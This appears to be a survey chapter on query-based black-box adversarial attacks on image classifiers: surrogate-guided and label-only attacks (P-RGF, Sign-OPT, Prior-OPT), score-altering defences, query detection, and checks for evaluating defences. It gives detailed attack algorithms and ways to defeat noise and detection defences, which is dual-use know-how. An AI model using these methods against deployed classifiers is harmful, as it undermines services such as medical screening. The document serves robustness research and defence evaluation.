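The eleven classifiers include four vision transformers and five convolutional networks. After 360 queries, the transformers had a higher average accuracy than the convolutional networks under both ZO-signSGD (28.0% and 20.5%) and the bandit attack (33.8% and 26.6%). Some networks do not follow this pattern. The bandit attack reduced ViT-B to 24.1%, below ResNet-50's 28.2%, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, kept the highest accuracy of all the classifiers under ZO-signSGD, at 34.3%.

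## Using a surrogate model, and attacking when only the label is returned

The attacks described so far use only queries to the target. A tester who owns another classifier trained for the same task, called a surrogate model, can also compute the surrogate's gradient and use it as a guess at the target's hidden gradient. This guess requires no queries and is often better than chance, since adversarial examples made on one network often fool another. However, an attack that relies on the surrogate alone cannot correct for differences between the two networks. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) combines the surrogate's gradient with queries to the target in a method called P-RGF, short for "prior-guided random gradient-free".

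### Sampling near the surrogate's gradient

Let v be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and let α be its cosine similarity to the true gradient. P-RGF measures slopes along q random directions of the form

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r ,$$

where r is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. It then averages the directions, weighted by their slopes, as NES does. The weight λ sets how closely the directions cluster around v. At λ = 0 they ignore it, and at λ = 1 they all equal it.

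The best weight depends on α, q and the number of image coordinates d:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{(1-\alpha^2)\left(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\right)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1}$$

This formula applies when α² lies between 1/(d + 2q − 2) and (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). Below that range the best weight is 0, and above it the best weight is 1.

With 50 directions on a 299 by 299 colour image, the upper limit on α is only 0.019, about the similarity that 100 random directions would give. Above this limit, the attack should use the surrogate's gradient alone, so P-RGF returns v and skips the 50 queries.

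For a weaker surrogate with α = 0.01, the best weight is 0.013 and the estimate's similarity to the gradient is about 0.0146, compared with 0.0137 for random directions alone. The gain is small because every direction partly remeasures the slope along v. PRGF, the 2021 method of Cheng, Wu and Zhu, measures that slope only once, which would raise the similarity to 0.0169. In theory, averaging v with an ordinary random-direction estimate, each weighted by its similarity to the gradient, also gives 0.0169. Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested averaging and found that it needed about as many queries as biased sampling.

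### When the surrogate misleads

The tester doesn't know α, but can estimate it. One extra query gives the slope along v, which equals α times the length of the true gradient. To estimate that length, P-RGF measures slopes along S random directions $w_s$ of length 1 and computes

$$\|g\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(w_s\cdot g)^2} ,$$

because each squared slope averages $\|g\|_2^2/d$. Cheng, Dong and colleagues used ten directions and repeated the estimate every ten steps. With ten directions, the typical error is about 22%.

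If the slope along v is negative, the attack reverses v. If the slope is close to zero, λ drops to zero and the attack continues with random directions. This adjustment matters because the surrogate becomes less useful as the attack proceeds. On Inception v3, the surrogate's gradient resembled the true gradient most at the start, and the best weight fell over later steps.

Using a surrogate with a fixed weight can work worse than using no surrogate. Under l-infinity on Inception v3, plain random directions fooled the network on 94.4% of images, but a fixed λ of 0.5 reduced this to 85.4%. The adaptive weight gave 93.8% and cut the mean number of queries per successful attack from 1,565 to 979.

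### Tiling and the comparison with the bandit attack

To add tiling, P-RGF draws the random part of each direction from the tiled space. The best weight then also depends on how much of the true gradient tiling preserves. If the tiled gradient has a similarity of 0.5 to the original and there are 7,500 tile values, using the surrogate's gradient alone is better only when α exceeds 0.057. The threshold rises because tiling makes the random directions more informative.

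Cheng, Dong and colleagues attacked three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 surrogate and a budget of 10,000 queries. In the table, "cost" is the mean number of queries, counting each failure as 10,000, and is calculated from their figures. "Tiles only" uses random directions with tiling, without a surrogate or a time prior.

| Norm | Target | Bandit: success | P-RGF with tiles: success | Bandit: cost | Tiles only: cost | P-RGF with tiles: cost |
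|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | Inception v3 | 97.2% | 99.1% | 1,130 | 990 | 730 |
| l2 | VGG-16 | 94.9% | 99.8% | 770 | 370 | 270 |
| l2 | ResNet-50 | 96.8% | 99.6% | 820 | 460 | 270 |
| l-infinity | Inception v3 | 94.7% | 97.3% | 1,570 | 1,290 | 1,060 |
| l-infinity | VGG-16 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 760 | 500 | 400 |
| l-infinity | ResNet-50 | 96.5% | 99.6% | 980 | 620 | 430 |

P-RGF with tiles needs 32 to 67% fewer queries than the bandit attack, but the surrogate accounts for only part of the difference. Random directions with tiles already needed fewer queries than the bandit attack in all six tests. Adding the surrogate cut the number of queries by a further 18 to 41%, with the largest saving on ResNet-50 under l2. The surrogate belongs to the same family of networks as ResNet-50, so that saving is close to the best case.

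The bandit attack may also have been run with poor settings. On VGG-16 under l2, its successful attacks averaged only 278 queries, but it failed on 5.1% of images. Ilyas and colleagues' own results on VGG-16 also combined quick successes with many failures.

The l2 figures are not comparable with those of Ilyas and colleagues because the radius here is $\sqrt{0.001d}$. For a 299 by 299 colour image, that is 16.4, more than three times the usual 5.

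### What the query count leaves out

A surrogate replaces some of an attack's queries with work that the query count doesn't include. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) object in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* that training a surrogate takes a very large amount of data similar to the target's own. Someone attacking an ImageNet classifier can download a suitable surrogate, but someone testing a private medical classifier may have nothing comparable.

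Some attacks need further training. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) cites DifAttack, which trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images before it queries the target. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that surrogate-assisted attacks do much worse when the surrogate and target have different architectures or the images come from a different domain.

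A published comparison should therefore state:

- the surrogate's architecture and training data, and whether the target learned from the same images;
- how many queries to the target, if any, went into training the surrogate, with these included in the total;
- how many surrogate gradients the attack computes per image, and how long they take;
- the result of the same attack without the surrogate;
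- the result with a surrogate of a different architecture.

The "tiles only" column shows that the surrogate does not account for the whole gap between P-RGF and the bandit attack, which is why this list includes the attack without the surrogate.

### Distance to the boundary as a loss

When a service returns only the predicted class, finite differences fail at the original image. A small change almost never alters the label, so the measured slope is almost always zero. A label-only attack needs another quantity that varies smoothly and that it can estimate from labels.

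Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, use the distance to the decision boundary, following an earlier attack called OPT. For a direction θ, define

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda>0 : x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|} \text{ is misclassified}\right\} .$$

Here g is a distance and λ is a length along the ray. The attacker looks for the direction θ with the smallest g(θ), which gives the smallest adversarial change.

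Binary search can measure g(θ) from labels. The attacker takes one point on the ray that the classifier labels correctly and one that it misclassifies, queries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the boundary. Narrowing the interval from 1 to 0.0001 this way takes 14 queries. OPT estimates slopes by finite differences of g, so it needs a new binary search for every random direction.

Sign-OPT uses one query to check whether a small change of direction shortens the distance to the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 3 along θ. The attacker turns slightly to θ + εu and queries the point at distance 3 along the new ray. If the classifier mislabels that point, the boundary along this ray is no farther than 3. If the classifier labels it correctly, the boundary is normally farther away. The query doesn't show whether the new distance is 2.9 or 2.999, and finding out would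 take a binary search.

The test can fail in two ways. The new ray may pass through a small misclassified region before distance 3 and return to the correct class, so the attacker wrongly concludes that the distance is longer. The attacker may also have measured g(θ) inaccurately. If the recorded distance is too large by more than a typical change in g, nearly every new direction will seem to be an improvement.

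One step of Sign-OPT goes as follows:

1. Draw Q random directions $u_1,\dots,u_Q$.
2. Query each θ + εu at the current distance, and record +1 if the label is still correct and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Multiply each direction by its recorded sign and average, which estimates the gradient of g.
4. Move θ against this estimate, choosing the step size by line search.
5. Measure the new distance by binary search.

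Cheng, Singh and colleagues set Q to 200 and started from the best of 100 random directions. Unlike ZO-signSGD, Sign-OPT takes the sign of each slope but keeps the full random vector. In their experiments, Sign-OPT worked better than ZO-signSGD, even when both used the same one-query test.

### What the missing magnitudes cost

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, worked out how accurate the signed average is. For q perpendicular random directions, its expected squared cosine similarity to the true gradient of g is

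$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right) .$$

With exact slopes the corresponding value would be q/d. Keeping only the signs therefore multiplies the cosine similarity by about 0.8, as in ZO-signSGD, so matching the accuracy of exact slopes takes about 1.6 times as many directions. If a binary search takes 14 queries and a sign takes one, signs give the same accuracy with about a ninth of the queries. This estimate leaves out the line search and the final distance measurement, but it explains why the method saves queries.

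It is also consistent with the paper's main claim, that Sign-OPT needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks. The table gives the l2 results on an ImageNet ResNet-50, from 100 random images. The distances are labelled as averages in the original table, but its success rates and the accompanying text suggest they are medians. Boundary Attack moves at random along the decision boundary, and Guessing Smart is a version of it that favours more promising directions. Guessing Smart can also use a surrogate, but was run without one here.

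| Attack | Distance, 4,000 queries | Distance, 30,000 queries | Distance, 160,000 queries | Share of images within 3.0 at 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 | 41.6% |
| OPT | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 | 34% |
| Guessing Smart | 16.69 | 13.27 | 12.88 | 12% |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 | 90% |

Sign-OPT got closer to the original image in 30,000 queries than any of the other attacks did in 160,000, but at 4,000 queries Guessing Smart was closer. The claim also omits HopSkipJumpAttack, a label-only attack from the same year that needed a comparable number of queries, according to the paper's appendix.

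The convergence proof is little help in choosing settings. Its bound contains a term proportional to d/√Q, which doesn't shrink as the attack takes more steps. At Q = 200 on a large image, d/√Q is about 19,000.

### Adding surrogates to Sign-OPT

Ma and colleagues added surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT as priors. They find the surrogate's boundary along the direction θ, hold that distance fixed, and differentiate the surrogate's margin at that point with respect to θ. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance, because turning the ray towards a lower margin also brings the surrogate's boundary closer. They don't differentiate the distance directly because it is found by binary search, which isn't differentiable.

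Two attacks use this prior. Prior-Sign-OPT treats it as one more direction, using only the sign measured along it and giving it the same weight as the others. This wastes a good prior, because even a perfect one (α = 1) would give the combined estimate a similarity to the true gradient of only 1/√q, or 0.07 for 200 directions.

Prior-OPT combines the signed random directions into one vector, uses binary search to measure the slope along that vector and along each prior, and weights them according to those slopes. For a 299 by 299 colour image, 200 directions and a prior with α = 0.1, the methods' formulas give expected similarities of about 0.022 for Sign-OPT, 0.029 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.10 for Prior-OPT.

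They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and reported that the attacks significantly outperformed 11 existing label-only attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The table gives mean l2 distances for some of their untargeted attacks on ImageNet. With one surrogate, they used Inception-ResNet-v2 to attack Inception v4 and ResNet-50 to attack the vision transformer ViT. With two, they added Xception for Inception v4 and ConViT, another transformer, for ViT. SQBA is an earlier attack that also uses a surrogate, and Triangle Attack searches low-frequency changes without one.

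| Attack | Surrogates | Inception v4: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | ViT: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 86.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Triangle Attack | 0 | 27.2 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| SQBA | 1 | 26.1 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 21.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 1 | 82.0 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 50.2 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 49.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 42.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
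| Prior-OPT | 2 | 42.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

On Inception v4, adding one surrogate more than halved the distance that Sign-OPT reached in 10,000 queries. On ViT with a ResNet-50 surrogate, Prior-OPT was slightly worse than plain Sign-OPT at 5,000 queries and clearly worse at 10,000, probably because the extra binary searches used more queries than the prior saved. Prior-OPT did better than Sign-OPT once ConViT was added as a second surrogate, so its claimed lead depends on having a surrogate that resembles the target.

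At 1,000 queries, Triangle Attack and SQBA performed best on both networks. Starting Prior-OPT from a direction found by white-box PGD on the surrogate reduced its distance on Inception v4 from 49.3 to 22.9 at that query budget. A tester should disclose such a start because it is itself a transfer attack.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add momentum to the same search. Their ARS-OPT method estimates the gradient at a look-ahead direction, which combines the current direction with accumulated earlier updates. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from surrogate models. They report outperforming 13 earlier attacks.

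### Tiling, memory and sign searches with labels

Reusing estimates from earlier steps is harder when the model returns only labels. A score-based attack starts at the original image and takes small steps, while many label-only attacks start from a distant misclassified image and make large moves at first. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured successive gradients during HopSkipJumpAttack on 50 ImageNet images and found them rather dissimilar for about the first 50 steps, then increasingly alike. Their attack therefore reuses earlier estimates only from nearby images.

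They also criticise tiling, because neighbouring pixels with very different values, such as those at the edge of an object, less often have gradients of the same sign. They instead smooth the random directions within regions of similar colour but not across edges. The criticism applies equally to score-based attacks that use tiles, because it concerns gradients in general.

Some label-only attacks resemble SignHunter. RayS follows much the same schedule of flips, starting from all ones, but keeps a flip only if it shortens the distance to the boundary. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a later attack called ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate flips at the same radius instead of measuring each distance precisely. Their own attack chooses its starting signs from the image's frequency content, which takes no queries, and keeps coherent regions together when it flips. They report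 that it does better than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when few queries are allowed.

### How label-only budgets compare with score-based ones

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries. On ResNet-50, Sign-OPT needed 30,000 queries to bring half the images within an l2 distance of 3. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests on the same architecture, the bandit attack averaged about 1,870 queries, including failures, at a radius of 5. Sign-OPT's figure is about 16 times higher, but the comparison is rough because the radii differ. Even so, the tester should use scores if the service returns usable ones.

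A well-matched surrogate narrows the gap between label-only and score-based attacks. Against ResNet-101, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate reached a mean distance of 2.8 in 5,000 queries, compared with 9.0 for Sign-OPT. But these are mean distances, and Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful within the same generous l2 radius used for P-RGF, 16.4 for a 299-pixel image. To compare a label-only attack with a score-based one, the tester should calculate the share of images on which each succeeds within the same ε after the same number of queries.

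Targeted attacks need far more queries than untargeted ones. After 20,000 queries against Inception v4, Sign-OPT's mean distance was still 16.3. With one surrogate, Prior-Sign-OPT reduced this to 11.7, but Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT, at 19.8. The attacker must also obtain an image of the target class to start from. Sign-OPT chose its starting direction using 100 such images from the training set. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack that uses no surrogate, explicitly includes the number of these reference images in its threat model. A tester should report this number alongside the query budget.

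## Defences that add noise, alter scores or watch the queries

Label-only attacks need many more queries than score-based ones, so a service can slow attackers down by adding noise to its scores or distorting them. It can also block users who keep submitting nearly identical images. Most of these defences don't retrain the network, so they take little compute. Unlike adversarial training, a defence that changes the scores but keeps every label doesn't move the decision boundary. All the adversarial examples still exist, and they are only harder to find for an attacker who relies on scores.

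### How noise affects a sign flip and a gradient estimate

Suppose every returned loss contains an independent random error with standard deviation τ. The difference between two losses then has an error of √2 τ. SignHunter judges each flip by one such difference, whose true size on a linear loss is 2ε times the block's contribution to the score. If the true differences for blocks of one size follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation S, the attacker picks the wrong sign for a share

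$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sqrt2\,\tau}{S}$$

of the blocks. Most of these mistakes fall on blocks that hardly affect the loss. A better measure of the damage is the fraction of the noise-free gain in loss that the attacker still achieves, which is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2\tau^2/S^2}} .$$

Halving a block halves its signal S if all its slopes agree, and cuts it to about 70% if they are unrelated. The noise stays the same, so the attack fails on the smallest blocks first.

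In the bandit attack, each noisy loss difference adds an error to the latent vector, but errors from different rounds are unrelated and partly cancel, while the contributions of the true gradient add up. For a fixed gradient and the additive update, noise multiplies the latent vector's cosine similarity to the gradient by the same factor as above, with S now the typical loss difference between the two probes. Cosine similarity grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the attack needs 1 + 2τ²/S² times as many rounds to make up for the noise. SignHunter can't make up for noise by running more rounds, because it decides on each block only once.

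As an example, take a 299 by 299 colour image, a gradient of length 1 and an l-infinity radius of 0.05. The defence adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every coordinate before classification, which to first order gives τ = 0.01. As in the earlier example, 6 by 6 tiles preserve a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the slopes in a tile typically add up to about 0.035. Suppose SignHunter's blocks consist of groups of 36 coordinates that agree as well as those in a tile, and different groups are unrelated.

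| Measurement | Typical loss difference S | Wrong sign | Gain or cosine kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter, blocks of 33,526 | 0.106 | 4% | 99% |
| SignHunter, blocks of 1,048 | 0.019 | 21% | 80% |
| SignHunter, blocks of 131 | 0.0066 | 36% | 42% |
| SignHunter, blocks of 33 | 0.0033 | 43% | 23% |
| Bandit, exploration 1.0, probe 0.1 | 0.0070 | 35% | 44% |
| Bandit, exploration 0.1, probe 0.1 | 0.0007 | 48% | 5% |

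The bandit attack needs about five times as many rounds to recover with the l-infinity settings of Ilyas and colleagues (first bandit row), and about 400 times as many with the shorter exploration length from the tests in *Random Logit Scaling* (second bandit row). A reviewer therefore can't interpret a failed bandit attack without knowing its exploration length and probe. The table also overstates SignHunter's performance, because it leaves out the false record losses that noise can create.

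### Random noise on the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) claimed in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* that adding a little noise to the input neutralises most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that this claim was too strong. In their analysis, how well the defence works depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe. When both were 0.01, NES still fooled a CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image.

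The numerical case leads to the same conclusion, since a steeper gradient enlarges the signal and the noise equally. Qin and colleagues also prove that the probability of the noise reversing a comparison is at most

$$\frac{2L\nu\sqrt d}{|h|},$$

where ν is the noise level, h the true loss difference and L the steepest slope of the loss. In the numerical case L is at least 1, so the bound is at least 10/|h|. It exceeds 1 for every loss difference in the table and rules nothing out. An upper limit on the attacker's mistakes could not establish protection anyway, because a defender needs a lower limit, as Fu and colleagues object.

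In experiments by Qin and colleagues, noise of 0.02 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 raised the bandit attack's failure rate from 2% to 54%, SignHunter's from 3% to 31%, and Square Attack's from 0% to 10%. Clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.0%. These failure rates are more credible than those from attacks left at their default settings, because Qin and colleagues first tuned the attacks' probes against the defence. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, noise raised Square Attack's failure rate from 16% to 39% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%.

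### Altering the scores and keeping the label

Adding noise to the input sometimes changes the predicted class. A later group of defences alters the scores after the network has computed them, so it can guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), or AAA, adjusts the logits so that the reported margin follows a chosen curve instead of the true margin. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the linear version reverses the slope within intervals of length 6. A fall in the true margin from 5 to 4, which is progress for the attacker, appears as a rise from 1 to 2. A second version replaces the straight segments with a wave. Attacks adapted to particular defences have since weakened some of these methods, including AAA.

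**Dashed Line Defense** (February 2026) also divides the margin into intervals of length 6, but it makes the reported value jump between two branches. Let x be the position of the true margin within its interval, from 0 to 1. With the default settings, the defence reports either

$$6\,(0.3+0.7x) \quad\text{or}\quad 6\,(0.3-0.3x)$$

above the start of the interval. On the first branch the reported margin falls with the true one, and on the second it rises as the true one falls. The branch changes every fiftieth of an interval. True margins of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, for example, appear as 3.90, 0.96 and 1.02. An attacker who moves from 3.0 to 2.8 sees a large improvement, and the further step to 2.6 then looks like a mistake.

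**Random Logit Scaling** (July 2026) multiplies all the logits by one random factor, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. Because the factor is positive, the largest logit stays the largest, but the logit margin can change by up to a factor of 20 between two queries. If a change to the image lowers the true margin by a tenth, the reported margin falls only about 56% of the time.

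**Gradient Confusion** (October 2026) is deterministic and requires access to the network. For each query, the defence of Javeri and colleagues

1. computes how every logit changes with every image coordinate,
2. works out which change in the scores would turn the gradient that an attacker infers furthest from the true one,
3. searches for a nearby list of probabilities that comes close to this, and
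4. restores the original top class if the search has displaced it.

Javeri and colleagues put the extra inference time at about 15%.

The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded against a defended network, at an l-infinity radius of 0.05. The rows for Random Logit Scaling use the range 0.5 to 10. Accuracy lost is in percentage points.

| Defence | Dataset and network | Budget | Bandit | SignHunter | Square Attack | Accuracy lost |
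|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input noise, 0.01 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 53.2% | 64.5% | 85.9% | 0.9 |
| Random Logit Scaling | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 54.2% | 24.5% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Random Logit Scaling | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 25.7% | 18.8% | 59.9% | 0 |
| AAA, wave version | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 38.1% | 32.1% | 43.4% | 0.1 |
| Gradient Confusion | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 28.1% | 14.5% | 30.7% | 0 |
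| Gradient Confusion | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 21.9% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 0 |
| Dashed Line Defense | ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | not tested | not tested | 27.7% | 0 |

Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on at least 97.9% of images in each of these settings. It also remained the most successful of the three attacks in every row that includes all three, so testing only against the bandit attack and SignHunter would make each defence look better than it is.

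### How much protection the 2026 results show

For Dashed Line Defense, Fu and colleagues prove that a search accepting only improvements has little chance of success, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a randomised version of the defence and images whose margin starts at 6 or more. If every step changes the margin by less than 1, the chance of success is at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If steps can change it by up to 3, the limit rises to 50%. The guarantee is therefore weak against attacks that begin with large changes, such as Square Attack.

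They also ran three modified versions of Square Attack. The most damaging one left WideResNet-50 with 60.9% accuracy under the defence, which they treat as the worst case. This version accepts worse images with a falling probability, and it left even the undefended network with 58.1%. Under l2, with a radius of 10 and 1,500 queries, the corresponding figures were 70.6% with the defence and 69.8% without it. The attack is weak and makes little use of the scores, so 60.9% is not a lower bound on accuracy under a better adapted attack.

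When Random Logit Scaling used factors from 0.5 to 1,000, Square Attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 48.5% of the ImageNet images, in 14 queries on average. The scores can hardly have guided the attack in so few queries. Nearly half of the images evidently have adversarial examples so common that trying a few random patterns is enough to find one, and hiding the scores can't protect those images.

A second test in *Random Logit Scaling* shows an attack failing against a vulnerable classifier. When the l-infinity radius doubled to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the bandit attack's success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 1.6% to 0.5%, while Square Attack's rose from 43% to 85%. The network cannot have become harder to fool, because every adversarial example inside the smaller radius is also inside the larger one.

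SignHunter did worse than the bandit attack against this defence, but better against input noise on the same ResNet-50. A likely explanation is that SignHunter compares each loss with the best one so far. A single query with a factor near 0.5 makes an image seem much closer to misclassification than it is, and later flips then have to improve on that misleading loss.

Javeri and colleagues attribute the effect of Gradient Confusion to the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the defence's scores. For ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees and was often near 50. An angle of 50 degrees corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.64, but black-box attacks on undefended models succeed with less than 0.2. Their convergence argument also requires the gradients to point in opposing directions, more than 90 degrees apart, and none of the average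 angles is that large.

AAA also casts doubt on this explanation. Its average angle settled at 8 to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, yet AAA cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 43.4%. The angle therefore can't account for most of the protection, and sudden jumps in the reported scores may matter more. On ViT-B/16, AAA also did better than Gradient Confusion against Square Attack (26.7% versus 33.8%) and SignHunter (15.1% versus 21.4%).

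A defence that loses no accuracy can still harm users who need the scores themselves. Javeri and colleagues measure how much a defence changes the scores by adding up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities, a total that can range from 0 to 2. On ImageNet the average was 0.58 for Gradient Confusion, 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. They set a limit of 0.5 for Gradient Confusion, their own defence, but it rescales the probabilities and restores the top class after the search that enforces the limit, which probably explains why the average exceeds it. Random Logit Scaling also raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points. That could matter to a hospital that sends low-confidence images to a doctor.

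### Detecting runs of similar queries

A service can also look for attacks in its query history without changing its scores. Qin and colleagues describe two detectors that compare each new image with earlier ones, and a third, AdvMind, that is designed to infer the sender's intent from the stored queries. Such detectors typically measure how far a new image is from the most similar earlier ones and raise an alarm when too many are too close.

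Both attack families produce such runs because they learn from differences between the losses of neighbouring images. In the bandit attack, the two queries in a round differ only slightly. With 6 by 6 tiles, a probe of 0.1 and an exploration length of 1, their l2 distance is about 1.2 on a 299 by 299 colour image. The image then moves by only 0.01 per coordinate before the next pair.

SignHunter takes larger steps, but every image it submits lies within the perturbation radius of the same photograph. No two of its l-infinity queries differ by more than 0.1 in any coordinate. By the time it reaches blocks of 66 coordinates, successive queries are typically 0.8 to 1.1 apart in l2 distance. Two images with independent pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would be about 211 apart. Real photographs are closer together than that, but the gap is still easily wide enough to set a detection threshold.

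Ordinary users also send similar images, such as frames from a video, a burst of photographs, or an upload repeated after a failed connection. Anyone who publishes a detector should report its false alarm rate on such traffic, not just on unrelated test images. If related queries arrive far apart, the defender must also keep a long history and compare new queries against it, which Qin and colleagues consider very demanding in storage and computation.

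The number of queries before an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. Square Attack often needs fewer than 25 queries on an undefended network, so a detector that reacts after 50 would miss many of its successes. Query detection combines well with random scores, because an attacker who repeats queries to average out the randomness is even easier to detect. Query detection offers no protection against an adversarial image made entirely on a surrogate model, because that image can succeed on the first query.

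### Checks to require before accepting a defence

*Random Logit Scaling*, Fu and colleagues, and Javeri and colleagues base their main results on score-based attacks. To find out whether a defended classifier is more robust, a reviewer should ask for five further tests, all at the same norm and radius.

1. **A white-box attack.** Run PGD on the network underneath the defence and submit the results to the defended service. If the defence preserves every label, all the images that fool the network will fool the service too. A low success rate for score-based attacks beside a high one for PGD means that the defence hides adversarial examples without removing them.

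2. **A transfer attack.** Make adversarial images on a surrogate and submit each one once. This attack reads no scores, so altering them cannot reduce its success rate. If it beats the score-based attacks, those attacks have failed to measure the classifier's robustness.

3. **Repeated queries.** Submit one image many times to see whether the scores vary. If they do, rerun the attacks with averaged scores and count every repetition. With ten repetitions and an unchanged budget of 10,000, SignHunter's failure rate against input noise on CIFAR-10 fell from 37% to 19% in the tests of Qin and colleagues. Under Random Logit Scaling with factors from 0.5 to 10, Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 40% with single queries to 72% with 50 repetitions.

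4. **A larger budget.** A defence that only slows an attack down will look strong at 1,000 queries. Against Random Logit Scaling on ResNet-50, the l2 bandit attack succeeded on 6.7% of ImageNet images with 1,000 queries in one paper and on 67.8% with 10,000 in the other. SignHunter's success rate under l-infinity rose only from 21.4% to 24.5%, as one would expect if the bandit attack can average out errors and SignHunter can't. Both papers list the bandit attack's l2 radius on ImageNet as 1,275, however, so a scaling mistake may have inflated the 67.8%.

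5. **An attack adapted to the defence.** Someone who knows exactly how the defence works should design it, and the paper should report its results on the undefended network as well. An adapted attack that does worse than the ordinary one is not a worst case. For Gradient Confusion on ViT-B/16, the better of two adapted attacks succeeded on 30.1% of images, while ordinary Square Attack under l-infinity reached 33.8%.

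The reviewer should then count an image as broken if any of the attacks broke it. Javeri and colleagues instead report the higher of the two adapted attacks' success rates, which were 24.0% and 30.1%. Together, those attacks broke between 30.1% and 54.2% of the images, depending on how many images both attacks broke.
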